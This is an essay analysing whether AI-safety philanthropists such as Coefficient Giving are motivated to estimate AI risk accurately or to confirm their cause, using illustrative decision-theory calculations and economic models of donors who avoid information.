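# Does a philanthropist's need for accurate estimates of AI risk counteract the pressure to confirm the cause?

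## The funders, and the two pressures on their estimates

A small number of foundations and wealthy donors pay for much of the work to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Their grants go to technical research, training programmes and policy groups. The worst danger they worry about is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody can look up the probability of such an event, so the funders estimate it, along with how soon powerful AI will arrive and how much difference money can make. Those estimates help determine whether a few hundred million dollars go to AI safety research or to malaria nets.

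People disagree about how far to trust funders' estimates of AI risk. Some argue that a donor who wants to do good needs an accurate estimate, because a wrong one wastes the money. Critics reply that a funder with ten years of grants behind it and a reputation to protect will find reasons not to change its estimate.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has been the field's main grantmaker for about a decade. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* puts its grants to the field at $330 million in total by 2023. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the work) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, including $352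 million committed in August alone.

Most of the money belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *The story behind our new name* says the organisation worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures for most of its history. Both the principal donors and the programme staff, who investigate and recommend grants, therefore influence any estimate. Other donors have begun to matter too, supplying over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that the organisation directed in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

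Coefficient Giving also funds causes other than AI, and has raised its 2026 commitment to the global health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, gave $2 billion as the year's expected total for all causes, but the GiveWell and AI commitments together already reach that amount. The figures presumably count different things, since some commitments run over several years.

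The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller. It organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, most of them related to AI. For 2026 the fund planned on $20 million to $40 million, including separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

The FTX Future Fund made grants in 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and offered prizes for arguments that would change its position on AI. It shut down when the exchange collapsed that November. The collapse also hurt effective altruism, the movement for using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The Future Fund and Coefficient Giving both drew many of their people from that movement. Dina (2026) reported in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist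 philanthropy* that the movement was still recovering in August 2026.

### From a probability to a budget

Coefficient Giving compares causes on three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much progress more money can buy. It uses these criteria as proxies for expected good per dollar, as Coefficient Giving (2025) explained when it announced its new name. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the letter that if an extra dollar does more good in one area than in another, the organisation should move money to the better area until the difference disappears.

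A toy calculation shows what this rule does with a probability. All the numbers here are invented. Let *p* be the probability of an AI catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, and let *B* be the budget for preventing it. Spending removes a small share of the risk, and each further dollar removes less than the one before, because the best projects get their money first. Suppose the share removed is 0.00025 × ln(1 + *B*/$100 million). The expected number of lives saved is then *p* × 8 billion × that share. Suppose also that the same money could save one life per $5,000 in global health. The funder should add to the AI budget until the last $5,000 saves exactly one expected life, and solving for that point gives

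*B* = $10 billion × *p* − $100 million.

At a probability of 10% the right budget is $900 million, and at 5% it is $400 million. At 1% or below, all the money should go to global health. That 1% is the funder's decision threshold, the probability at which it would move its money elsewhere. The threshold also depends on how much of the risk money can remove. If that share halves, the threshold doubles, so a funder can also go wrong by believing too readily that its grantees' work helps.

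Real funders are less mechanical than this. GiveWell does use an explicit bar, which it last set at eight times a fixed benchmark. But for aims like reducing the chance of a global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving finds formal calculation less useful for single grants and relies on ranking and qualitative judgement. Berger's rule applies within cause areas and only "sometimes" across them. The big estimates come in earlier, when funders choose their causes. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a team that began work around 2019 on the beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes. The slogan "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" summed up the team's hypotheses about AI.

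Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is closer to the textbook model. Each evaluator (there were twelve in 2025) enters a function for every applicant that describes how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn enters functions for how far to defer to each evaluator. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn makes the final adjustments. The results can differ greatly from the fund's plan. In 2025, the fund had expected the three evaluators on its "Freedom" track, which looks for work against concentrations of power, to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but they recommended $13.99 million.

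### Why a funder would want the truth

The accuracy incentive is what a funder gains from holding a true estimate, which lets its money do more good. Its force is clearest when such a funder is compared with a commercial sponsor of research. A cigarette company that pays for studies of lung cancer sells more cigarettes if they find smoking harmless, and loses money if they correctly find harm. It has this financial interest whatever its scientists believe.

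A philanthropist who compares causes has no product to sell. In the toy calculation, a funder that believes the risk is 10% when it is really 1% spends $900 million on AI and saves about 46,000 expected lives, when global health would have saved 180,000. A funder that believes the risk is 1% when it is really 10% spends the $900 million on global health and saves 180,000 lives, when AI would have saved about 460,000. Both errors are terrible by the funder's own standards, and neither benefits it. On this argument, even a donor who has spent ten years on AI should be glad to learn that the risk is small, because the money can protect children from malaria instead.

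Coefficient Giving fits this description better than a single-cause charity would, because the causes competing for its money have their own staff within the organization to argue for them. Berger, who spent most of his time there on global health and US policy, recalls in the letter that he initially doubted the AI work was as important or as tractable as colleagues thought. The contrast with commerce is imperfect, since Moskovitz was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, as Matrice Jacobine (2026) relays from The New York Times in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

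The argument has a bigger problem. A foundation that misjudges a risk doesn't run out of money and close, as a company that misjudges its market does. Coefficient Giving lists poor feedback loops among the reasons philanthropic money so rarely goes where it would do the most good. In the toy example, the people harmed by the error are those who would otherwise have lived, and neither they nor the funder ever find out. As Campos and Schiff observe, extinction can happen only once, and if no catastrophe comes, it is very hard to show that any particular grant prevented it. They contrast this with the environmental movement, which can measure water quality and carbon emissions.

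So the incentive to be accurate depends entirely on what people at the funder care about. It may be strong if they care a great deal about results, but it competes with motives whose rewards and penalties come much sooner.

### What pulls towards the old answer

Confirmation pressure is anything that makes one answer more comfortable for the funder than another, regardless of which is true. At these funders it has at least three sources, which work differently and could need different remedies.

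Identity is the hardest source of pressure to separate from honest belief. Campos and Schiff trace the field to a few overlapping communities: transhumanists, the "rationalists" around the blog LessWrong, and effective altruists. They report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". People who already think AI very dangerous are the most likely to apply for a job funding work on it, so a funder's estimates can be biased upward even if nobody deliberately distorts a figure. Once hired, anyone who gives a lower estimate is disagreeing with their friends as well as their employer. Coefficient Giving has made its own view public in *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, which suggests that this "may be the most important problem of our time". However, Campos and Schiff also count openness to inconvenient truths among the culture's norms. Giving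 people status for changing their minds offers a community some protection against this bias, though it is an open question whether they also gain status for changing their minds about the cause that holds the community together.

Sunk commitments would matter even to a funder with no such culture. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and a $68 million renewal over three years for the research group Epoch AI. It says its staff also encourage grantees to propose bigger plans and help to create new organisations. If its estimate of AI risk fell by half next year, people who left other careers at its urging would be harmed. Strictly, money already spent should not affect the next decision, but promises to people are harder to set aside. In his letter, Berger asks programme staff to take full ownership of a problem, as a general manager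 would, and admits that this trades off against weighing each dollar at the margin. This approach may well produce better grants, but it also seems likely to make the person who knows most about a problem the last to conclude that it matters less than everybody thought.

An estimate that made the organisation's early bets on AI look foolish would now hurt its reputation with outsiders. Berger told Smith that those bets "have aged really well and look quite prescient", and the announcement of the organisation's new name lists its funding of AI safety from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, among its achievements. In 2015, concern for reputation probably pushed the other way. Berger says that the cause seemed weird to most people and that weirdness has drawbacks, so a funder that cared only about its reputation would have stayed out.

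### Unwelcome in both directions

Confirmation pressure can push the risk estimate down as well as up. An estimate is unwelcome if accepting it would embarrass the funder or undo its plans, and such an estimate can be higher or lower than the current one.

If AI turns out to be far less dangerous than the funder believed, the funder spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the wrong cause and the critics were right. The opposite error gets less attention. If the danger was larger or nearer than the funder believed, the funder spent too little and started too slowly. In the letter, Berger comes close to admitting this. People who expected AGI soon (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work that people can do) had made much more accurate predictions than Berger, who had started each of several years half expecting progress to slow down, which it never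 did. Technical AI safety grants, a narrower category than the $351 million above, were only $46 million in 2024 before rising to $157 million in 2025.

A high estimate can also discredit particular grants. Open Philanthropy once gave $30 million to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff recount that some people in the field think the grant helped speed up AI progress and so added to the danger, while its defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. The worse the risk from fast progress, the more that argument matters. And a funder who came to think catastrophe likely but nearly impossible to prevent would have to spend the money on something else, despite the higher estimate.

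Berger's admission deserves some credit because it was somewhat embarrassing to make, but perhaps not very much, because it supported the organisation's existing wish to grow. A published admission that AI risk had turned out smaller than the staff believed, followed by cuts, would be stronger evidence.

### Four tests

Accusations of motivated reasoning are easy to make. AI companies gain if people think the risk is small, safety funders gain if people think it is large, and one can make similar accusations about climate change or nuclear war. To assess them, one has to say what a funder would do differently under each pressure.

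A funder that wants the truth should be willing to pay for criticism from people who do not depend on its grants. The terms matter more than the offer itself, because a prize whose judges share the funder's outlook may reward only small corrections.

One way to check a funder's estimates for bias is to see whether they move in both directions. If an estimate already reflects everything the funder knows, nobody should be able to predict which way the next revision will go. A long run of revisions towards greater danger is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't prove bias, since the news may really have been alarming. It helps to know whether outsiders who had the same news but no stake in the cause revised their estimates as far.

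The recent growth in AI spending is weaker evidence than it looks that money follows the estimates. Coefficient Giving attributes its faster AI spending partly to shorter timelines, meaning earlier expected dates for AI of this power, which is what the accuracy argument predicts. But it also cites a coming wave of new philanthropic money, and it is expanding its global health and farm animal work in the same year. As late as March, Berger had warned in the letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. When every budget grows, the funder doesn't have to cut one programme to fund another. Cases in which an estimate fell and a programme lost its money are better evidence.

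Some forecasts about AI have already come due, so we can compare them with what happened and check whether a funder's errors lean one way. Honest forecasters also make errors, but over many unrelated questions those errors should fall on both sides. If the questions are related, a single honest mistake about the speed of AI progress could push dozens of forecasts off in the same direction, and from outside that would look just like bias.

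## When a true estimate is worth having: the decision-theory case

A funder that would make the same grants at a 5% risk of catastrophe as at a 50% risk gains nothing by learning which figure is right. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better one can expect a decision to turn out if one answers a question before deciding. The EA Forum's *Value of information*, a reference entry on effective altruism's main discussion site, splits this into the chance that the answer changes the decision and the size of the improvement if it does. If a funder cares only about results, its incentive to get an estimate right equals the value of that information.

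### A worked example

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend on AI safety or global health. The numbers here are again invented, and simpler than the earlier ones. Each $1 million buys 200 × *p* units of good in AI safety, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, and 10 units in global health. The decision threshold is therefore *p* = 5%, above which AI safety does more good per dollar. The funder currently estimates *p* at 15% and plans to spend everything on AI safety.

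Suppose an inquiry would give an estimate of 2% with probability 0.2, or 18.25% with probability 0.8. The weighted average is 15%, the same as the funder's current estimate.

| Answer | Chance | Units of good if the money stays in AI | Units of good if the funder follows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 400 | 1,000 (health) |
| 18.25% | 0.8 | 3,650 | 3,650 (AI) |
| Weighted average | | 3,000 | 3,120 |

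So the inquiry is worth 120 units. A funder paying for it out of the same $100 million would break even at a price of about $3.8 million.

All 120 units of value come from the low answer. Four times out of five, the inquiry returns 18.25% and the funder gains only reassurance. This is a problem for the accuracy argument, because the inquiry has value only if the funder is willing to act on the answer it least wants to hear.

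If the inquiry gives the low answer, the funder gains 600 units by switching to health. But admitting the error has a downside for the funder, perhaps a hard conversation with the principal donor and a lot of grantees who feel let down. If the funder counts that downside as 400 units, it still switches, but the inquiry is worth only 40 units to it, and it would pay about $1.3 million for the inquiry instead of $3.8 million. If it counts the downside as more than 600 units, it leaves the money in AI whatever the inquiry finds, and has no reason to commission one.

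Spending $60 million on global health produces 600 units of benefit. Hardly anyone would say openly that avoiding embarrassment was worth that much. But nobody at a foundation faces the choice in those terms, because the embarrassment is certain and immediate, while the 600 units are an estimate of benefits to strangers. A larger budget should help a bit. With $1 billion to spend, switching would gain 6,000 units, and a chief executive's embarrassment probably wouldn't grow tenfold, though the number of disappointed grantees might.

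### The rule against refusing free evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this result in 1967. Whatever the funder learns from an inquiry, it can still do what it would have done without one, so it cannot expect to do worse by inquiring. It can expect to do better if at least one possible answer would change its choice. Good assumed that the evidence is free, that collecting it doesn't alter the risk itself, and that the decision maker updates by the standard rules of probability and picks the option with the highest expected value.

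Some people seem to have good reasons for not wanting to know. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* sets out the standard explanation, which is that learning has a hidden drawback in such cases. Once that drawback is made explicit, the problem is an ordinary trade-off between it and the benefit of a better choice. The embarrassment in the example is one such drawback. This diagnosis seems right, but it offers limited comfort because people prefer to hide embarrassment. Rather than admit to it, a funder that declines an inquiry will more likely say that the results would have been inconclusive, which will quite often be true.

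Good's proof also requires the funder to have a definite probability. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as a funder who puts AI risk "somewhere between 1% and 30%". Their result holds under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide, but it depends on how one treats a series of decisions. This limitation probably matters less in practice than in theory, because the funder has to set a budget, and a budget implies something close to a definite probability.

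Another gap in the usual principle seems more relevant to foundations. Ye points out in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that the principle favours free evidence over no evidence, but does not favour more informative evidence over less. (Ye proposes a replacement that does, for "resolute" agents, roughly those who stick to the plan they made beforehand.) A funder could therefore satisfy the usual principle by asking sympathetic colleagues for a review. In the example, suppose their review would return 10% with probability 0.2 and 16.25% otherwise. The average is still 15%, but neither answer is below the 5% threshold, so the review is worth nothing to the decision, however careful the reviewers are.

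Accurate inquiry is more valuable when evidence is thin. Askell (2017), in *The Moral Value of Information*, argues that when we have little evidence about how well something works, our beliefs about it have low resilience, and the next piece of evidence may well change them a lot. Estimates of AI risk are an obvious example. Askell (2019), in *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*, goes further and argues that when two options have equal expected value, one should fund the one with less evidence behind it, because the results can guide later spending.

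That could be an argument for funding AI safety over malaria nets, and a convenient one for a funder that already prefers AI safety. It holds only if the funder learns something from the grants, which is doubtful when feedback is so poor.

### When no answer would change the budget

Suppose AI safety work is 100 times as valuable as in the first example, so that $1 million buys 20,000 × *p* units. A donor might believe this because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, as well as killing everyone alive. The decision threshold drops to 0.05%. Even if the inquiry returns 2%, AI safety buys 40 times as many units as health. No result the inquiry could return would change where the donor gives, so the inquiry has no value.

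Higher stakes give a funder more reason to get the risk right only if some believable estimate lies on the other side of the threshold and would change the decision. Donors who count all future generations equally have the most at stake, but they also have the least use for an accurate *p* when choosing between AI and health.

A biased *p* doesn't harm that particular choice, either. If the funder says 15% and the truth is 2%, the funder still makes the right choice. The bias harms other people who use the figure, such as a donor who cares only about people alive today and whose threshold is 5%, or a government deciding how strictly to regulate.

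The funder's own decision now depends on the factor of 100 and on whether its grants reduce the risk at all, but its incentive to answer these questions accurately also seems weak. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that its AI grants achieve nothing, and that an inquiry could settle the matter. Suppose also that the 20,000 is an average that already allows for this chance. If the grants prove useless, the funder moves $100 million to health and gains 1,000 units, so the expected gain from the inquiry is 100 units. At the original estimate of 15%, $1 million of AI spending is worth 3,000 units, so the funder should pay at most about $33,000 for the inquiry.

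This result sounds absurd, but it arises because the funder's only alternative in the example is health, which it considers a minor good by comparison. If the funder could also support a second AI programme, unrelated to the first and half as good in expectation, the same inquiry would be worth about $4.8 million.

### Small errors are cheap

In these examples the funder puts all its money in one place, but real funders divide it, because each field offers diminishing returns. A simple way to describe this is to say that spending *x* on AI does *p* × *a* × ln(*x*) units of good and spending *y* on health does *b* × ln(*y*), where *a* and *b* measure how much each field has to offer. Berger's rule of equal good from the last dollar then means *pa*/*x* = *b*/*y*. So the share of the budget that should go to AI is

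*pa* / (*pa* + *b*).

If *a* is 20 times *b*, the AI share is 75% at a risk of 15%, 50% at a risk of 5%, and 23% at a risk of 1.5%. The share no longer jumps at a risk of 5%. Any change in the estimate changes the split, so every informative inquiry is worth at least a little. The inquiry that returns 2% or 18.25% would be worth about $3.6 million, close to its value in the all-or-nothing version. But if *a* is 2,000 times *b*, the AI share runs from 97% at a risk of 1.5% to 99.7% at a risk of 15%, so very high stakes still make the budget insensitive to the estimate.

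The same formula gives the cost of a wrong estimate. Suppose the true risk is 5%, *a* is 20 times *b*, and the funder has $100 million. The last column below shows how much a funder with the right estimate could waste and still do as much good as one with the wrong estimate.

| Estimate the funder acts on | Share to AI | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | 50% | $0 |
| 6% | 55% | $0.4 million |
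| 10% | 67% | $5.7 million |
| 15% | 75% | $13.4 million |
| 50% | 91% | $42.5 million |

An error of five percentage points loses about 14 times as much good as an error of one point. Near the best split, a dollar does almost the same good in either field, so misallocating the first few million dollars does little harm. After that, the loss per dollar rises because the funder is cutting excellent health projects to pay for mediocre AI ones.

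So the accuracy incentive checks large biases much better than small ones. Reporting a 5% estimate as 6% costs the funder $400,000 out of $100 million, and even a mild wish to avoid an argument would outweigh that. Reporting it as 50% wastes more than two fifths of the budget.

Small biases in different factors multiply. The AI share depends on the risk multiplied by everything that goes into *a*, including how much of the risk money can remove and how good the available projects are. If three members of staff each overstate a different factor by 44%, none of them has made an outrageous claim, but the product is about three times too high, which is as bad as using 15% in place of 5%. Together the three overstatements cost $13.4 million, while any one of them alone would cost $1.6 million.

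### How funders describe their own thresholds

For grants to help people alive today, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) originally asked for benefits worth at least 100 times the cost, measured in dollars to an average American. Giving cash to extremely poor households would achieve about that much, assuming that doubling anyone's income does them equal good. Then GiveWell's best unfunded charities began to look 5 to 15 times better than cash, and Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* concluded that the bar should be closer to 1,000 times the cost.

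Open Philanthropy's staff had made rough calculations for 33 of the larger grants in scientific research and US policy, worth $73 million in total. All 33 cleared the old bar, but only eight, worth about $32 million, cleared the new one. One grant to the research project Target Malaria made up more than half of that $32 million. Open Philanthropy added that the calculations were probably optimistic, because programme officers did them for grants they already wanted to make.

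Even unbiased estimates would show every grant clearing the old bar, since a funder doesn't make grants that fall short of it. But an officer who knows the bar also knows how optimistic an estimate has to be to clear it. Staff made most of these estimates before they had the higher bar to aim for, which is a reason to take the shortfall against it seriously.

Open Philanthropy took it seriously enough to publish it, but planned no rapid change of direction. Its reasons included that one or two huge successes in science could justify the whole portfolio, and that working in varied fields teaches a funder things it would not otherwise learn. Both reasons are respectable, but a funder could have given them with almost any estimate.

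The bar did not apply to AI. Open Philanthropy had stopped applying it to all its giving a couple of years earlier, because of considerations about animals and future generations. The FTX Future Fund, by contrast, later announced which changes in its AI estimates would change its spending. The closest Open Philanthropy came to a threshold for AI was a statement by Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. The term means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later restated this as at least 10% by 2036.

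Karnofsky called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give a probability of at least 1%. Without the 10% view, he wrote, AI would probably still be a focus area, but he would not give it such high priority. That sounds like the formula with diminishing returns, where the AI share falls from 67% to 17% if *p* falls from 10% to 1% and *a* is 20 times *b*.

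Karnofsky didn't need a precise forecast to place the chance above 10%. In the survey he considered most useful, AI researchers had said when they thought there would be a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but both fall within 20 years of 2016. Karnofsky distrusted such surveys and relied more on long technical discussions with three friends, the AI researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, though he acknowledged they weren't a representative sample. Those discussions may have been enough to judge whether the chance was above 10%. But he had met the three through GiveWell and effective altruism, so his main check on the estimate came from people who shared much of his outlook.

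Nine years later Karnofsky defended the general approach in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thinks AI is far more dangerous than Open Philanthropy did, and he blamed the organization for expecting powerful AI too late. Karnofsky accepts that his forecast has changed a lot. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and he now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031. But he denies that a poor prediction implies a poor decision.

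Karnofsky argues that predicting anything well takes a lot of work, so he often tries to put only as much effort into a prediction as he needs to make a good decision. He compares himself to a financial trader, who cares a lot about whether to buy or sell and how to hedge, and much less about the full range of future prices. He felt that a chance of 10% to 50% by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He also spent considerable time on what the organisation should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

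In decision-theory terms, he is claiming that every estimate between 10% and 50% led to the same decision, so narrowing the range was worth little. The claim is coherent, and it isn't just an excuse made up afterwards, since the 2016 post already based the decision on a lower bound and didn't attempt a precise forecast.

But it covers less than he needs, because how much to spend, unlike whether to act urgently, is not a yes-or-no question. In the formula, moving *p* from 10% to 50% raises the AI share from 67% to 91%, and a funder that acted on 10% when the truth was 50% would waste the equivalent of $15 million in every $100 million. Coefficient Giving also attributes part of its recent AI expansion to shorter timelines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that timelines within the old range did not affect the amount spent.

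### Choosing among AI projects

The staff who made the grants may not have been acting on their average forecast anyway. According to another comment on Yudkowsky's post, many of them thought money could achieve more if AI arrived early and the danger was high, so they aimed most of the AI safety funding at those scenarios.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, and a dollar does five times as much good if it does. Multiplying each chance by the good a dollar does gives 1.0 for the early case and 0.8 for the late one, so the funder should lean towards the early case even though it is only a quarter as likely. The two cases balance when the chance of early AI is one in six. If a dollar does 50 times as much good in the early case, they balance at about 2%, and the forecast hardly matters.

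If this is what happened, a staff member who expected AI around 2050 could have made much the same grants as one who expected it around 2030. Mistaken forecasts may therefore have misdirected little money, but the staff would also have had little incentive to correct them. The grants would have depended more on the multiplier of 5 or 50, sometimes called leverage, which is even harder to check than a date.

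Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the multiplier. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and estimates how good the future would be in each if humanity avoids an AI takeover. Its two estimators put that value 30% to 50% higher for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes it more likely that a tiny group seizes power. So if the two dates are equally likely, a person who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.5 points there.

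Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start today may well meet that condition, but that funders probably don't, because new projects need time to grow and it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. It therefore advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035.

These figures are very uncertain. The two estimators differ by a factor of about five on how good the 2027 world would be, though they roughly agree on how it compares with 2035. They also say that on a different day they might easily have ranked the early world highest. With this much uncertainty, a funder that wanted to justify its existing grants could easily choose estimates that supported them.

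Still, Forethought gives a good reason why forecasts matter once a funder has chosen AI as a cause. Outreach to students and building a community of safety researchers in China both take years to pay off, so they look much better if AI comes late. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques look best if it comes soon. Suppose a five-year training programme does 10 units of good if it finishes before transformative AI arrives and none otherwise, while a quick project does 6 units either way. The training programme is the better choice only if the chance of transformative AI within five years is below 40%. At 25% its expected value is 7.5 units, and at 50% it is 5. The 40% threshold is well inside the range over which informed people disagree. Karnofsky's comment also fits this, since he says that many people with the shortest timelines wanted more alignment research and less policy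 work, although he thinks following them would often have made the grants worse.

Confirmation pressure is probably weaker when a funder is choosing among AI projects. Replacing a student programme with a research grant disappoints some grantees, but nobody has to concede that AI was the wrong cause. However, these choices depend mostly on when AI will arrive and which techniques work, rather than on the overall level of risk. If the risk of catastrophe is a tenth of what the funder believes, at every date and for every kind of AI system, then all its projects against that catastrophe are worth a tenth as much and their ranking stays the same. The funder could therefore choose well among them even with a greatly inflated estimate.

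The level of risk does matter when the projects address different dangers. Forethought distinguishes preventing an AI takeover from improving the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. If the takeover risk is 5% rather than 50%, a grant that removes a fixed share of it prevents a tenth as much risk. A grant against coups is nearly twice as likely to matter, because the chance of avoiding takeover is 95% rather than 50%. The value of the coup grant relative to the takeover grant is therefore 19 times as high.

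A funder that came to believe the lower figure would therefore have a strong reason to move money, and it could do so without leaving AI. That option makes the lower figure easier to accept, but it also gives the funder a comfortable alternative to malaria nets, which might do more good.

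## Models in which a well-meaning donor avoids information

In the worked example, a funder could turn down a useful inquiry because admitting an error would be embarrassing. Economists have also described donors who would turn it down even if nobody else would know, because they enjoy believing they have done good and evidence can undermine that belief.

Niehaus (2020), in *A theory of good intentions*, notes that Americans give about 2% of GDP to charity each year, yet only 3% of donors say they have done any research to compare how effective charities are. For someone giving $50, the research may not be worth the time. That explanation doesn't fit a foundation, but Niehaus offers another that could apply to both, which is that what donors want may be to believe they achieved a good result.

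### A donor who believes the best

In Niehaus's model there is some fact that the donor cannot see, such as whether a school is any good. The donor receives a first signal about it and then decides what to give. A second signal arrives afterwards, perhaps an evaluation or a progress report. Finally, the donor takes satisfaction in how the beneficiary is doing, as far as the donor can tell. Niehaus writes the donor's total payoff as

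*u*(*d*) + E[*v*(*d*, *θ*)],

where *d* is the gift, *θ* is the hidden fact, *u* covers the donor's own interests, and *v* is the satisfaction the gift would bring if the donor knew *θ*. The expectation E uses whatever the donor believes after the second signal.

Donors in this model believe the most pleasant thing that the evidence hasn't ruled out, even if that means treating a remote possibility as certain. They are over-optimistic only about things they will never observe. They correctly predict how often good and bad reports will arrive, so they never learn from experience that they are biased.

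Niehaus's example is a person who sponsors a child overseas. With no news, the sponsor can picture the child doing well at school. A school report might confirm that picture, which leaves the sponsor no better off, or contradict it. In general, a donor is never better off with more informative feedback after giving, and is worse off if the feedback might rule out what they would have liked to believe (Proposition 1).

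Before the gift, whether the sponsor wants information depends on what will come out later. If no report will ever come, the sponsor would rather not know whether the school is any good. But if the sponsor knows that news of the child's graduation will arrive anyway, an early warning about a bad school is useful, because the sponsor can choose differently and avoid the disappointment. According to Proposition 2, the donor's ideal is to learn in advance exactly what would come out later. With less information, the donor could still be disappointed, and any more would spoil a comfortable belief that nothing would have contradicted.

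The earlier example with $100 million shows how much this can matter. AI grants did 3,650 units of good if the risk was 18.25% and 400 if it was 2%, against 1,000 for global health, and the inquiry had a one-in-five chance of finding the lower risk. Without the inquiry, a donor of Niehaus's kind assumes that the risk is 18.25%, funds AI and enjoys the full 3,650. Here is the donor's average satisfaction in each case:

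| | No inquiry | Inquiry before giving |
|---|---|---|
| The truth never comes out | 3,650 | 3,120 |
| The truth comes out after the grants | 3,000 | 3,120 |

If the truth never comes out, the inquiry reduces the donor's satisfaction by 530 units but raises the good actually done by 120. If the truth will come out anyway, the donor gains 120 from the inquiry, as a donor who cared only about results would. So a donor who cares only about feeling good can behave like a truth-seeker if somebody else will publish the answer. But the donor would never arrange publication, because 3,650 is better than either figure in the bottom row.

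### When the catastrophe does not happen

A donor who sponsors a child can at least see whether the child graduates. Suppose that AI would cause a catastrophe with probability 15% if nobody paid to prevent it, and that a donor's grants remove a tenth of that risk. The probability of no catastrophe is then 86.5%, made up of 1.5 percentage points in which the grants prevented one and 85 in which none would have happened anyway. The donor sees the same outcome in both cases and can always believe that the grants saved the world, although that belief is true only about one time in 58.

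If the true risk is only 2%, there is a 98.2% chance that the world avoids catastrophe, but only a 0.2% chance that it does so because of the grants. When the risk is smaller, the grants do less good, yet the donor is more likely to end up satisfied with them.

Extinction is an extreme case because no donor survives it to be disappointed. Every donor who receives the second signal receives the same one. The donor therefore has no later disappointment to prepare for and, by Proposition 2, no reason to look at evidence beforehand.

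AI funders do get feedback on other matters, though; everybody will eventually find out what AI systems can do in 2030, for example. The model therefore predicts that funders will want forecasts of things that will become public anyway, but will be much less keen to learn whether their past grants reduced the risk. Coefficient Giving's support for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, fits the first half of that prediction, but it is equally consistent with a funder that cares about results. A better test would compare how much funders spend on finding out whether old grants worked with how much they could learn by trying.

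A donor who believes whatever is most pleasant may exaggerate the danger or understate it, depending on the motive for giving. Niehaus distinguishes several motives. A "pure" altruist wants the beneficiary to be well off, whoever or whatever is responsible. In the case of AI, this donor is happiest believing that AI is harmless, and so sees little reason to give. A donor who wants to have made a difference is happiest believing that the danger is grave and that the grants are working. A donor who gives out of guilt prefers to think that the danger is small or that nobody can do anything about it, because either belief excuses a small gift.

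If people who have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety are like any of these types, they are probably closer to the second. Niehaus also conjectures that giving perpetuates itself, because someone who has given once has a motive to believe the gift worked, and that belief leads to another gift. Among people who have never given, the same wishful thinking would more often produce low estimates of AI risk. A critic who uses this model to explain away a funder's high estimate should therefore be ready to apply it to people who dismiss the danger and keep their money.

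The motive also affects what grantees tell the donor. When the donor is a pure altruist, a charity raises the most money by publicising the need and keeping quiet about its own effectiveness. Niehaus thinks this helps to explain why so many charities advertise suffering and so few publish results, and notes in a seminar abstract that competition between charities doesn't remove the incentive. AI safety has a similar imbalance. There is far more published evidence that AI systems can misbehave than that particular grants have made a catastrophe less likely. But the second kind of evidence is also much harder to produce, so the imbalance would exist even if every grantee were frank.

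### Donors whom the model does not fit

Some donors care about what happens to people whether or not they ever hear about it. For them an inquiry is worth what it was worth in the decision-theory case. Most funders presumably care about both the result and the feeling of having achieved it. Let *w* be the weight a funder puts on the good actually done, and 1 − *w* the weight on its own satisfaction. If the truth will never come out, the inquiry in the example is worth

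120*w* − 530(1 − *w*),

which is positive only if *w* is above about 82%. That is a demanding standard. A funder could care four times as much about real results as about its own satisfaction and still decline the inquiry.

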